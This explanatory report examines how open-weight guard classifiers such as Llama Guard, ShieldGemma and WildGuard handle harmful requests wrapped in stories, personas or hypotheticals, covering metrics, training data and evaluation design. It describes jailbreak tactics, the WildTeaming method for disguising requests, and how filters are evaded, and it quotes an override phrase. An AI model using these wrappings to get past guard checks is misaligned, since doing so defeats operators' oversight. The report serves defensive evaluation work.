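# Open-weight safety classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma against role-play prompts

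## What guard models do and how their detection of role-play prompts is measured

A guard model is a classifier, separate from a chatbot, that labels a user's message or the chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use guard models to block requests for help with violence, fraud, weapons and similar harms. Several developers have published open-weight guard models, which anyone can download and run, whatever the licence terms. Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023, Google published ShieldGemma in 2024, and at least half a dozen other families now exist.

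The easy case for a guard model is a plain request, in which the user asks for something harmful directly. A role-play prompt places the same request inside a fiction, a persona or a hypothetical. Role-play used this way is a kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a chatbot give a reply that its developers trained it to refuse. But most role-play is innocent. People write novels and play games with chatbots, so an operator cannot block every prompt that begins with "imagine".

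### Before the chatbot, after it, or both

Prompt classification judges the user's message before the chatbot answers, and response classification judges the chatbot's reply. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's first guard model, treats these as two tasks because users mostly ask for information and chatbots mostly supply it. One model does both tasks, and only the wording of its instructions changes.

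The guard model's input also depends on which message it is classifying. Under the template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the operator must leave out the chatbot's reply when the guard model classifies the user's message. When it classifies the reply, the template includes both, because the user's message gives context. This matters for role-play because a prompt classifier has to score a request without seeing the reply. A request for a crime scene in a thriller, for example, might produce usable instructions or only atmospheric description.

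Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, the model card for the 2025 version, describes the trade-off between filtering prompts and filtering replies, though an operator can do both. Filtering prompts stops unsafe material before the chatbot responds, while filtering replies lets the chatbot try to handle an unsafe prompt safely and blocks only unsafe replies. In some of Meta's internal tests, prompt filtering reduced violations more than reply filtering did, but it also raised the refusal rate more.

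Guard models are separate from the chatbot's own refusals. Developers train refusals into the model that writes the reply, and a persona prompt works directly on that model by instructing it to behave as somebody else. A guard model has its own weights and only labels the conversation, so it does not have to write the story or play the part. Still, most guard models are themselves language models, and Meta warns that attacks aimed at Llama Guard 4 could bypass it or alter its behaviour.

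Once a guard model has labeled a message, the operator can block it, log it or send it elsewhere. IBM's *Anthropic launches most powerful AI model yet, with new safety guardrails* describes a closed system in which classifiers around Anthropic's Fable 5 model pick out requests in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic routes those requests to a less capable model.

### Three ways to wrap a request

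To illustrate the differences with a harmless example, suppose a restaurant does not want its chatbot to give away the recipe for the house soup. The plain request is "What is the recipe for the house soup?"

A user can ask for the recipe as a short story in which an old cook, on her last evening in the kitchen, teaches her apprentice the soup measure by measure. Most of the words are now about the cook and her apprentice, and the forbidden part is only a clause near the end. The request is also indirect, because the user appears to want a story and the recipe would arrive as dialogue. A classifier that relies on a text's general meaning or on certain words has less evidence that the request is forbidden.

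In a persona prompt, by contrast, the user tells the chatbot that it is Bruno, a retired chef who keeps no secrets, and then asks Bruno for the recipe. The original question may stay word for word, but the user adds instructions about how the chatbot should behave, which in practice can run to several paragraphs. Users can reuse these instructions with any question, and people share them online as templates with the question left blank. Researchers use the term "in-the-wild jailbreak prompts" for jailbreaks that they collect from forums and chat communities.

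With a hypothetical, the user says she is preparing a lecture on trade secrets and asks what the soup recipe would be if the restaurant had decided to publish it. This framing may add only a sentence, mainly to state an innocent purpose. That purpose could well be true, but no classifier can check it from the text. It makes no difference for the soup, because answering reveals the recipe either way, but it does matter for other requests, such as a novelist's question about how poisons work.

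Users combine these freely. A persona may tell a story for a lecture.

### Harmful content and manipulation are different things

A guard model can check text for harmful content (a request for something harmful) or for manipulation (an attempt to get a chatbot to drop its rules). People often conflate the two, which causes much of the confusion about role-play results.

In *AprielGuard* (2025), a report on its own guard model, ServiceNow's SLAM Lab scores unsafe content and manipulation separately and gives an example of each combination. A greeting is safe and involves no manipulation. A bare question about making a bomb is unsafe but involves no manipulation. An instruction to ignore everything above and reply with "Hello" is manipulative but safe. A no-rules persona followed by the bomb question is both unsafe and manipulative.

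The Bruno prompt with the question left blank is manipulative but not harmful, so a guard model should pass it if it looks for harmful content and flag it if it looks for manipulation. IBM, which makes the Granite Guardian family, lists harm and jailbreaking as separate criteria. In an example from its documentation, a user asks the chatbot to play a bad doctor who makes mean comments and to diagnose a headache. Granite Guardian outputs "yes" for this prompt under the jailbreak criterion. That fits IBM's definition, which covers attempts to obtain "undesired" content as well as harmful content, but few people would call the headache question dangerous.

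Meta refers developers to a small separate classifier, Llama Prompt Guard 2, for prompt attacks. In ServiceNow's comparison, that classifier had a recall of 0.77 on benchmarks of manipulation and 0.02 on benchmarks of harmful content, which it was not built to detect. Similarly, if a benchmark counts every persona template as a positive, a guard model built to find harmful content will be marked wrong for correct answers. For role-play, it is more useful to measure whether the model detects harm, since an operator who hosts fiction or games cannot treat a persona as an offence. The model should flag harmful requests inside role-play prompts and leave harmless ones alone.

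### Recall, false positives and the threshold

Most guard models can give a score as well as a label. In Llama Guard, the score is the probability that the first word of the output is "unsafe". An item counts as unsafe if its score is above a threshold, which the operator can change.

Take an invented guard model and a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
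|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92 | 25 | 92% | 25% | 78.6% | 0.85 | 83.5% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 10 | 80% | 10% | 88.9% | 0.84 | 85% |
| 0.8 | 65 | 3 | 65% | 3% | 95.6% | 0.77 | 81% |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard model flags. At a threshold of 0.5 it is 80 out of 100, and the 20 misses are false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the model wrongly flags, here 10 out of 100. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: the model flagged 90 prompts in all, 80 of them rightly, so precision is 80/90. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

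F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.889 × 0.80 / 1.689 ≈ 0.84

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so F1 is high only when both are high. But F1 can stay almost the same while false positives rise. When the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.3, F1 hardly changes, but the number of harmless prompts flagged rises from 10 to 25. The same happens with real guard models. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can count as safe or unsafe. When ServiceNow switched from counting it as safe to counting it as unsafe, recall on harmful content rose from 0.87 to 0.94, the false-positive rate doubled from 0.09 to 0.18, and F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.88.

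Accuracy, the share of all items that the model labels correctly, is worse still as a guide, because it depends on the mix of the test set. If *p* is the share of harmful items, then

accuracy = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × (1 − false-positive rate)

Accuracy is 85% with an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts at the middle threshold. If only 10 of 1,000 messages are harmful, which is closer to ordinary traffic, the same model at the same threshold flags 8 of the 10 and also 99 harmless ones. Accuracy rises to 89.9%, but a model that never flags anything would reach 99%. On a set of only harmful prompts, accuracy equals recall, and a model that flags everything scores 100%.

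Precision and F1 also depend on the mix of harmful and harmless messages. In the example of 1,000 messages, precision falls to 7.5% and F1 to about 14%. Meta reports a recall of 69%, a false-positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61% for Llama Guard 4 on English replies. With those rates, an even mix would give an F1 of about 77%, so harmless replies probably outnumber harmful ones in Meta's test set, although averaging over risk categories (the kinds of harm the model looks for) also affects F1. Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on the mix, and together they are the most informative pair to report. Many jailbreak benchmarks contain only harmful items, and for those *AprielGuard* reports recall alone, which leaves the false-positive rate unknown.

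### The same request, plain and wrapped

The best test of whether role-play hides requests from a guard model is to score each request twice, once plain and once wrapped in role-play, and count how often the label changes.

Suppose the invented model flags 80 of 100 harmful requests when they are plain and 60 when the tester wraps each one in a story. The pairs might include 57 flagged both times, 17 missed both times, 23 flagged only when plain and 3 flagged only when wrapped. McNemar's test, the standard check for such data, uses only the 26 pairs whose labels differ, because the other 74 give no information about the effect of the wrapper. It squares the difference between the 23 and the 3 and divides by their sum, (23 − 3)² / 26 ≈ 15.4. If the wrapper made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur only about one time in twenty.

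Researchers have already used this design to test chatbots' own refusals. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B complied with 2.5% of 520 harmful requests from the public AdvBench list, and with 34.2% when they were placed inside a role-play. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) used 2,587 matched pairs that presented the same task as real and as hypothetical. A small DeepSeek model refused outright 5.8 percentage points less often under the hypothetical framing, and it switched from refusal to compliance about twice as often as the reverse. A guard model might do better or worse on the same pairs.

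Comparing one set of plain requests with a different set of role-play prompts is much weaker evidence. A guard model might flag 95% of weapons requests and 60% of fraud requests, whether or not they are wrapped in role-play. If the plain set is 80% weapons and 20% fraud, recall is 88%. If the role-play set has the proportions reversed, recall is 67%. The 21-point gap comes entirely from the mix of topics, though it looks like a weakness to role-play. Real benchmarks also differ in length, in the strictness of their labels and in their risk categories. ServiceNow's comparison gives Llama Guard 3 a recall of 0.68 on its harmful-content benchmarks and 0.37 on its manipulation benchmarks. That difference doesn't isolate the effect of disguising a request, because the two groups of benchmarks contain different requests and test for different things.

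Testers using matched pairs should also put harmless requests into the same wrappers, since a model that flags every story would otherwise get a perfect score. They also need to check that the wrapped version still asks for the harmful thing, because a story can turn a request for instructions into a request for atmosphere. The number of wrappers per request also affects the results. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* includes a smaller experiment with three automatically generated role-plays per request, which counted a request as a success if at least one of them worked. Success rates ranged from 46% to 62% across models. Best-of-three is a fair model of a persistent user, but its success rate is always at least as high as the average over single attempts.

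### The main model families

The table below lists the most often mentioned guard models, with sizes in billions of parameters (B), the numerical weights a model learns in training. Meta's documentation still lists Llama Guard 4 as its latest safeguard model, and NVIDIA's *llama-guard-4-12b* (2025) gives its release date as 29 April 2025. NVIDIA's *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B* gives that model's release date as 21 October 2024, and Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* describes the newer version, which IBM built on a base model from April 2026. The most recent model is Shieldstral. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, published on 4 August 2026, the operator writes a yes-or-no question about the text and the model returns a score.

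| Family | Maker | First release | Sizes | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | December 2023 | 1B, 7B, 8B, 11B, 12B | Llama Guard 4, 12B (April 2025) |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 2024 | 7B | Original release |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2024 | 2B, 9B, 27B | ShieldGemma 2, 4B, for images (2025) |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | October 2024 | 2B, 3B, 5B, 8B | Granite Guardian 4.1, 8B (2026) |
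| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 2025 | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | Original release |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 2025 | 20B, 120B | Original release |
| AprielGuard | ServiceNow | 2025 | 8B | Original release |
| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | August 2026 | 3B | Original release |

The model families differ a lot in age. ShieldGemma's successor classifies images, so text-only comparisons from 2025 or 2026 that include ShieldGemma usually use a model from 2024.

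## The first Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, 2023 to 2024

Google released ShieldGemma in July 2024, seven months after Meta's first Llama Guard. Before these two models, the obvious tools for filtering a chatbot were online services designed to moderate human posts and comments, such as Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation API. Inan and colleagues criticize these services because they don't distinguish a user's question from a chatbot's answer, their rules are fixed, customers can't retrain them, and they run on small models.

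Meta and Google each fine-tuned a general language model, training it further on labeled examples. Meta used the smallest Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, and Google used Gemma 2 in three sizes. Each fine-tuning set had only about 10,500 examples, so the content of those examples matters a good deal for role-play.

### Llama Guard's input and output

The input to Llama Guard has four parts:

- The guidelines are a numbered list of risk categories, with a description of what is unsafe and what is allowed in each.
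- The task type specifies whether the model should judge the user's messages or the chatbot's.
- The conversation can be a single message or several turns.
- The output format requires "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the content is unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second.

The six original categories are violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, and self-harm. For each one, Meta's template lists what a chatbot should not do and what it can do. Under criminal planning, a chatbot can explain how crimes are committed without giving enough detail to serve as a roadmap. It should not help people plan crimes, "especially when the person indicates that they may act on the information".

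The template doesn't mention fiction, personas or hypotheticals, but its clause about acting on the information affects them indirectly. A user who asks for a burglary scene in a novel gives no sign of planning a burglary, whatever their real intent, so the request lacks one of the signals that the guidelines treat as making a request worse.

Inan and colleagues illustrate prompt and response classification with an example in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard should label the question safe and the reply unsafe, with the code for criminal planning. The user has disguised nothing, and the prompt classifier is right to pass the question because the crime appears only in the reply. A role-play prompt can produce the same pair of labels when its wording is mild and the reply is harmful, but the user may have wanted that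 harmful reply from the start.

Llama Guard's score comes from the first token of its output (a token is the unit of text a language model produces in one step), so a single score covers all the listed categories. The model gives its verdict before it names a category, without writing out any reasoning about what the user is actually requesting through a story. An operator can get a score for one category by putting only that category in the guidelines, which is how Meta measured its results by category.

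### Meta's training data

Meta took its prompts from an Anthropic experiment in red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a chatbot and try to make it behave badly. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, about 80% of which came from roughly 50 people.

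From this collection, Inan and colleagues kept the first message of each conversation they used and discarded the rest. An internal Llama model wrote new replies to these messages, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team then labeled every prompt and every reply as safe or unsafe and assigned it a category. The result was 13,997 pairs:

| Category | Prompts | Replies |
|---|---|---|
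| Violence and hate | 1,750 | 1,909 |
| Sexual content | 283 | 347 |
| Criminal planning | 3,915 | 4,292 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 166 | 222 |
| Regulated or controlled substances | 566 | 581 |
| Self-harm | 89 | 96 |
| Safe | 7,228 | 6,550 |

Meta used three quarters of the pairs for training and the rest for testing. Criminal planning accounts for 58% of the unsafe prompts. Only 89 concern self-harm, and about 67 of those would have gone into training. Keeping only first messages also excluded any role-play that a user builds up gradually, for example by agreeing on the characters first and making the request three turns later.

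### Training the model to ignore missing categories

Operators have different rules, and a site for adults may not want to block sexual content. Meta wanted Llama Guard to judge a conversation only by the categories in its input, so it altered training examples in two ways. The first was to delete a random selection of the categories that the example did not violate, which left the label unchanged. The second was to delete every category that the example did violate and change the label to "safe". Meta also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise that the third category is always criminal planning.

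Suppose a training example asks for help stealing a bicycle. If the input lists all six categories, the correct output is "unsafe" plus the code for criminal planning. If the input lists only sexual content and self-harm, the correct output is "safe". Llama Guard's "safe" label therefore means only that the text violates none of the listed categories, and the text may still be harmful.

This makes the model adjustable, but it complicates tests on role-play. If a tester's list lacks the relevant category, Llama Guard may miss a role-play request because of the missing category rather than the role-play. Running the plain request with the same list shows whether the list or the role-play caused the miss. Meta changed the list in Llama Guard 2, which has eleven categories.

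Both alterations changed the guidelines but not the request. Inan and colleagues do not describe Meta putting requests into a story or giving the chatbot a persona while keeping the "unsafe" label. Such training would have taught the model to ignore the story or persona, just as shuffling taught it to ignore the numbering.

### One question per principle in ShieldGemma

Google's ShieldGemma checks text against one safety principle at a time. The *ShieldGemma model card* describes an input that casts the model as a policy expert, then gives the user's message, the chatbot's reply if there is one, and a single principle, and ends with the question of whether the text violates that principle. The output starts with "Yes" or "No". The card lists four principles, covering dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit information, so a full check takes four runs.

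Under the principles for prompts, a prompt "shall not contain or seek generation of" the forbidden content. A request for a story with working bomb instructions would violate the principle on dangerous content because it seeks those instructions. As with Llama Guard, no principle mentions fiction as an excuse or a disguise.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, turn the answer into a score with this formula:

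score = [exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + α] / [exp(LL(Yes)/*T*) + exp(LL(No)/*T*) + 2α]

LL(Yes) is the log-likelihood of "Yes", the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "Yes" as its first token, and LL(No) is the same for "No". *T* is a temperature and α is a small constant, and raising either one pulls the score towards 0.5. Google reported its results with *T* = 1 and α = 0, which reduces the formula to

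score = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.39 and "No" 0.56, the score is 0.39/0.95 ≈ 0.41, ignoring all other tokens. Setting *T* to 2 would raise it to 0.45, and setting only α to 0.1 would raise it to 0.43. Neither setting can raise it past 0.5, because the more probable answer always keeps the higher score. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 therefore cannot catch a missed request by changing *T* or α.

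To get a single verdict, Google takes the highest score across all the harms and classifies the prompt as unsafe if that score is above the threshold.

### An invented request that passes all four principles

Suppose a user wants an abusive letter that mocks a neighbour, Martin, for his stammer. The plain request asks for the letter. In the wrapped version, the user asks for a scene from a village comedy in which a landlady reads aloud, from start to finish, the letter she is about to push under Martin's door. The scores below are made up:

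| Principle | Plain request | Wrapped request |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Harassment | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Hate speech | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Sexually explicit information | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 0.89 | 0.41 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the operator blocks the plain request and lets the wrapped one through, although both would produce a letter that the user can print and deliver. The harassment principle covers abusive content aimed at another individual, but in the comedy Martin is a character, and nothing in the text shows that he is also the user's neighbor.

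Taking the maximum also overlooks that two principles came close to the threshold. If the scores for harassment and hate speech were independent probabilities, the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − (0.59 × 0.62) ≈ 0.63, which is above the threshold. They are not really independent, since both depend on whether Martin exists, so the combined figure should lie between 0.41, the maximum score, and 0.63.

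A threshold of 0.4 would flag the letter, but it would also flag some real comedies with unpleasant landladies. Zeng and colleagues concede that ShieldGemma may already be too conservative in places and advise operators to adjust the threshold to their own use.

### Google's synthetic training data

Most of ShieldGemma's training data came from language models. Google adapted a method from *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) for producing test prompts automatically. A language model lists harmful topics, text formats and places, then writes prompts that combine items from the lists.

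For ShieldGemma, Zeng and colleagues limited this step to English and to four harms: hate, dangerous content, sexual content and harassment. Language models, by default Google's Gemini, generated 50,000 user prompts and 50,000 prompt-reply pairs. A second process added 20,000 more. One language model criticised a batch of examples and suggested improvements, and another used the suggestions to write new examples, half intended to add variety and half to be more difficult. Google also added 14,000 items from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public human preference dataset, again using only the opening of each conversation.

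That made 134,000 items, too many for people to label, so Google selected 15,000. An older model, Gemma 1, estimated the probability *p* that each item violated any of the policies. Google favoured items with *p* close to 0.5, where Gemma 1 was least certain, and spread the selection over clusters of similar texts.

This method tends to drop disguised requests that Gemma 1 misses completely, along with innocent questions. If a request of either kind has a *p* of 0.05, its margin is 0.45. Google kept 10% of the high-margin items in case the older model had been wrong with high confidence. Even so, the final set probably held more disguised requests that Gemma 1 had partly detected than ones it had missed, though Google published no count of either.

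Three people rated each selected item, and the majority decided the label. Google used 10,500 items for training and 4,500 for testing, half of them prompts and half pairs. It then enlarged the training set by swapping identity terms, for example one ethnicity for another, so that the model would treat groups alike.

The raters considered six harms, the four above plus violence and obscenity, and Google trained the model on all six. But the pipeline had not targeted violence or obscenity, and the test set had only 70 examples of violence and 40 of obscenity. Google reported separate results only for the other four harms.

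### The 10.8-point gain over Llama Guard

Google's main comparison uses AU-PRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. To draw the curve, a tester lowers the classifier's score threshold step by step and records precision and recall at each step. A common way to compute the area is to rank all items by score and average the precision at each harmful item. If a test has five prompts and the two harmful ones rank first and third, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average is about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, while a random one gives roughly the share of harmful items in the set.

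| Model | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.887 | 0.778 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.907 | 0.782 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.886 | 0.811 |
| Llama Guard 7B | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 0.856 | 0.588 |

The 9B model beats Llama Guard by 6.0 points on the first set and 15.6 on the second. The average difference is 10.8 points, though Zeng and colleagues write it as a percentage. They took Llama Guard's figures from earlier papers instead of running the model themselves, and those figures are for Llama Guard without any examples in its input. With two to four examples per category, Inan and colleagues had already reached 0.872 on OpenAI's set, which would cut the gap there to 3.5 points.

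OpenAI's set is also a poor test of role-play. Its 1,680 texts come from a large web scrape, and Google notes that their style matches neither user prompts nor chatbot replies. Google ran them through ShieldGemma as replies to an empty prompt. ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, is therefore the only public test in either paper that could provide evidence about personas.

A further weakness of AU-PRC here is that it measures only the order of the scores. Suppose a guard model gives every harmful role-play prompt a score of 0.3 and every harmless prompt 0.1. Its AU-PRC is a perfect 1, but the model flags nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

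Meta published results at a fixed threshold of 0.5 only on its own test set. On prompts, Llama Guard had 86.4% recall and 88.0% precision, while GPT-4, working from instructions alone, had 94.7% recall and 71.7% precision. Llama Guard had an advantage because its training and test prompts came from the same crowdworkers, so its scores measure how well it handles the kind of request it was trained on.

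### How much role-play the data contained

Meta trained Llama Guard using prompts from a dataset released by Ganguli and colleagues. They report that Anthropic staff, testing informally, succeeded with "roleplay attacks", which asked the chatbot to play a malevolent character, but that the released data doesn't include these attacks. Llama Guard's training data therefore probably contained few or no persona attacks. Crowdworkers may still have occasionally framed a request as a story, since their instructions were open-ended and encouraged creativity, but nobody published a count of such prompts.

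The record for ShieldGemma is less clear. In their own demonstration of the method, Radharapu and colleagues used a list of text formats that included short stories, novels, plays and screenplays. One resulting prompt asked for a graphic novel about starting a forest fire. They also instructed the language model to add a persona, but in their examples the persona describes the person asking, such as their religion and home region, rather than a role for the chatbot.

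Even in that demonstration, the wrapping was unreliable. The researchers checked a sample of 120 prompts by hand and found that 85% used a text format in a plausible way. A common failure was a plain request for how to get away with something.

Google may have used the same formats for ShieldGemma, and Radharapu contributed to both projects. But Zeng and colleagues name only emails, tweets and FAQs as examples of the use cases they generated. In the one prompt they print in full, a restaurant worker looking for a head chef asks for a report on how bad-tempered head chefs are. The request includes a respectable purpose, so ShieldGemma's data contained at least some mild framing of that sort. Whether it contained stories or personas is undocumented.

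The test data did include personas. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,166 messages that people typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna in March and April 2023. Of these, 7.10% are labeled toxic and 1.75%, about 178, have an extra label for jailbreaking. Jailbreaks are defined as a special case of toxic messages, so they should make up about a quarter of the toxic messages. The paper's three printed examples of jailbreaks are all persona prompts, one of which casts the chatbot as a famous horror writer free of censorship.

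Neither Meta nor Google reported how its model did on the jailbreaks in ToxicChat, although Lin and colleagues had introduced a measure of this, recall on the jailbreaks alone. ShieldGemma's 15.6-point lead on ToxicChat could therefore come from the jailbreaks, the other toxic messages or both.

Lin and colleagues also trained the same small language model on different datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat, with results that suggest how much the training data matters. The version trained on six older datasets combined, including tweets and film reviews, flagged 37% of the toxic messages but only 5% of the jailbreaks. The version trained on the training half of ToxicChat flagged 69% of the toxic messages and 84% of the jailbreaks.

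The second result is probably too high, because both halves of the data came from the same two weeks of traffic and may share persona templates. The model was also much smaller than Llama Guard. Still, the gap between 5% and 84% is too large to ignore, and it was public about two months before Llama Guard was. Inan and colleagues trained experimental versions of Llama Guard on ToxicChat. With a fifth of the training data, these versions matched a plain Llama 2 trained on all of it. The version Meta released did not include this training.

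Doubts about ToxicChat's labels came later. *CourtGuard* (2026), which audits several benchmarks, attributes part of the disagreement over these labels to ToxicChat using two labels where most guard models give one verdict. A single verdict fits the two labels poorly when a chatbot refuses a jailbreak attempt, because the prompt was hostile but the conversation ended safely. Neither Meta nor Google raised this problem in 2023 or 2024.

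### What the makers said about adversarial prompts

Neither paper discusses role-play. Inan and colleagues mention jailbreaking once, as one reason chatbots need guardrails. They list prompt injection as a limitation, but there the text inside the conversation works as an instruction to the guard model, which is a different problem from a story that makes a request look innocent. Meta also hired outside contractors to attack Llama Guard, but the concern was what the model might write if somebody used it as a chatbot.

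Google claimed more for ShieldGemma than Meta did for Llama Guard. Zeng and colleagues present their pipeline as a way to produce adversarial data and argue that careful training data is critical for robustness to adversarial prompts. Their policy also has a sentence covering prompts that are harmless in themselves but "intentionally crafted to manipulate the LLM into generating harmful responses", which would include many persona templates. The four principles that operators put into the model's input omit this sentence.

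However, Zeng and colleagues use "adversarial" loosely. They divide their test set into benign and adversarial examples, where an adversarial example is any that the raters found to violate a policy, including a blunt insult. They report no separate test on jailbreaks, so the paper gives no evidence for or against robustness to disguised requests.

Google is more cautious in its documentation. On the *shieldgemma-2b* page, which covers the smallest model, it warns that ShieldGemma is highly sensitive to how the operator words a principle and might behave unpredictably where a text requires a good understanding of ambiguity and nuance, as most fiction does. According to Google's *Model Page*, the safety evaluation focused mainly on fairness because the models only produce scores for "Yes" and "No". Radharapu and colleagues had warned more specifically about the underlying method in 2023, saying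 that relying on prompts written by language models risks overlooking new attack patterns, including jailbreaks.

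## Training guard models on disguised requests, from WildGuard onward

Meta trained the first Llama Guard on few persona prompts, if any, although experiments with ToxicChat had already suggested that examples of jailbreaks could make a large difference. The Allen Institute for AI put many disguised requests into the training data for WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model released in June 2024, a month before ShieldGemma. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) describe the model and its training data in *WildGuard*, and they also published the data.

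### Disguises from real conversations

Rao and colleagues started with plain requests, mostly written by language models. The harmful ones cover 13 risk categories across privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. The harmless ones include questions that only look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and safe questions about sensitive topics.

They then disguised many of these requests with a method called WildTeaming, which has three steps:

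1. OpenAI's moderation API picks out potentially harmful messages from two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.
2. GPT-4 separates each message into what the user wants and the tactics the user tried. The tactics go into a pool.
3. For each plain request, the method draws two to seven tactics from the pool at random and uses them to rewrite the request.

Suppose a user tells the chatbot that it is Bruno, the retired chef, and must open every answer with a cheerful greeting, then asks for the soup recipe. GPT-4 would record the recipe as the aim, and the persona and the greeting as two tactics. The method could then apply both tactics, plus a third from another user's message, to a request for the restaurant's list of suppliers.

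The first step has a weakness similar to the one in ShieldGemma's data selection. If the moderation API misses a disguised request, the tactics in that request never enter the pool. The API misses many of them, with an F1 of only 6.8% on the disguised prompts in WildGuard's own test set, so the pool probably favours jailbreaks in which the harmful content is still fairly visible.

Many of the tactics are probably role-play, since personas and fictional settings were common in users' jailbreaks at the time. But Rao and colleagues don't classify the tactics in their main description of the data, and they don't report separate results for role-play. Because each prompt mixes several tactics, their scores for disguised prompts don't measure how well WildGuard handles a persona or a story alone.

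### Harmless requests in the same disguises

The training set has 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with a reply. Most come from the synthetic requests described above:

| Synthetic items | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22,575 | 8,948 |
| Disguised | 20,267 | 20,089 |

The remaining items are real users' messages, prompts annotators wrote for older safety datasets, and examples built around replies that are hard to classify.

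Rao and colleagues disguised harmless requests too, so that the model would learn to judge the request precisely. If every disguised prompt in the data were harmful, a model could do well in training by flagging anything that resembles a jailbreak. Because the disguised prompts are split almost evenly between harmful and harmless, a model that did this would make many errors. In the invented example, the training data would include Bruno giving away the secret recipe, labeled harmful, and Bruno explaining how to peel an onion, labeled harmless.

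GPT-4 supplied many of the labels. In a check of 500 items, its prompt labels matched those of the majority of human annotators 92% of the time. Other researchers have since translated WildGuard's data to train and test guard models in more languages.

### WildGuard's results on plain and disguised prompts

The test set contains 1,725 prompts with replies, each labeled by three people. These are the F1 scores for prompt classification, as WildGuard's own makers reported them in 2024:

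| Model | Plain prompts | Disguised prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 70.5% | 32.6% | 37.9 points |
| Llama Guard 2 | 85.6% | 46.1% | 39.5 points |
| GPT-4 | 93.4% | 81.6% | 11.8 points |
| WildGuard | 91.7% | 85.5% | 6.2 points |

Llama Guard 2 was much better than its predecessor on plain prompts, but its performance dropped just as much on disguised ones, while WildGuard's dropped far less.

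The comparison favours WildGuard, however. Its training and test prompts came from the same process, so it was trained on disguises similar to those in the test. Young found in 2025 that guard models did worse on newly written prompts. Rao and colleagues also concede that models built around other risk categories might score lower on their test.

WildGuard's developers retrained it with one part of its data left out at a time, which gives a better idea of how much the disguised prompts helped. Without the synthetic disguised prompts, F1 on the disguised half of the test fell from 85.5% to 77.1%, which is still 31 points above Llama Guard 2. Most of WildGuard's lead therefore came from something else. Its risk categories may have matched those of the test, or the rest of its data may have helped, since it still included real users' messages and prompts from people who had deliberately attacked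 chatbots.

In a separate experiment, Rao and colleagues placed guard models around a chatbot called Tulu 2 and sent it 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless requests, all disguised. The guard models checked both the prompts and the replies:

| Guard model | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 0.8% |
| Aegis-Guard, stricter version | 12.4% | 16.0% |
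| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |

Aegis-Guard, another open-weight guard model, appears fairly effective on harmful requests, but the system refused 40 of the 250 harmless ones when using it, compared with one when using WildGuard. The disguises again came from WildTeaming, so this experiment also tested WildGuard on familiar tactics.

### Meta's separate jailbreak detector

Meta instead left the detection of manipulation to a second, small model, Prompt Guard, which operators can run beside Llama Guard. The first version has 86 million parameters and classifies text as benign, injection or jailbreak. An injection is an out-of-place instruction to a language model, such as one hidden in a web page that a chatbot reads. According to its model card, *Prompt Guard 86M*, a jailbreak explicitly tries to override the chatbot's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or its training.

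Meta recommends checking users' messages for jailbreaks but not injections, because developers usually want to let users interact with an application flexibly. It recommends checking outside material for both. The recommendation for users' messages is fairly lenient towards role-play, since a user who assigns the chatbot a character has not necessarily told it to ignore its rules.

Version 2 of Prompt Guard drops the injection class, which Meta found too broad to be useful. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the model checks only for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful. Meta keeps it separate from guard models such as Llama Guard because some prompts are designed to evade filters for harmful content. Meta gives the example of DAN ("do anything now"), a well-known family of persona prompts. An operator who runs both models can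 stop a message that only one of them flags. Meta also warns in its Llama Guard 4 card that attacks could bypass that model, which is another reason to add a second check.

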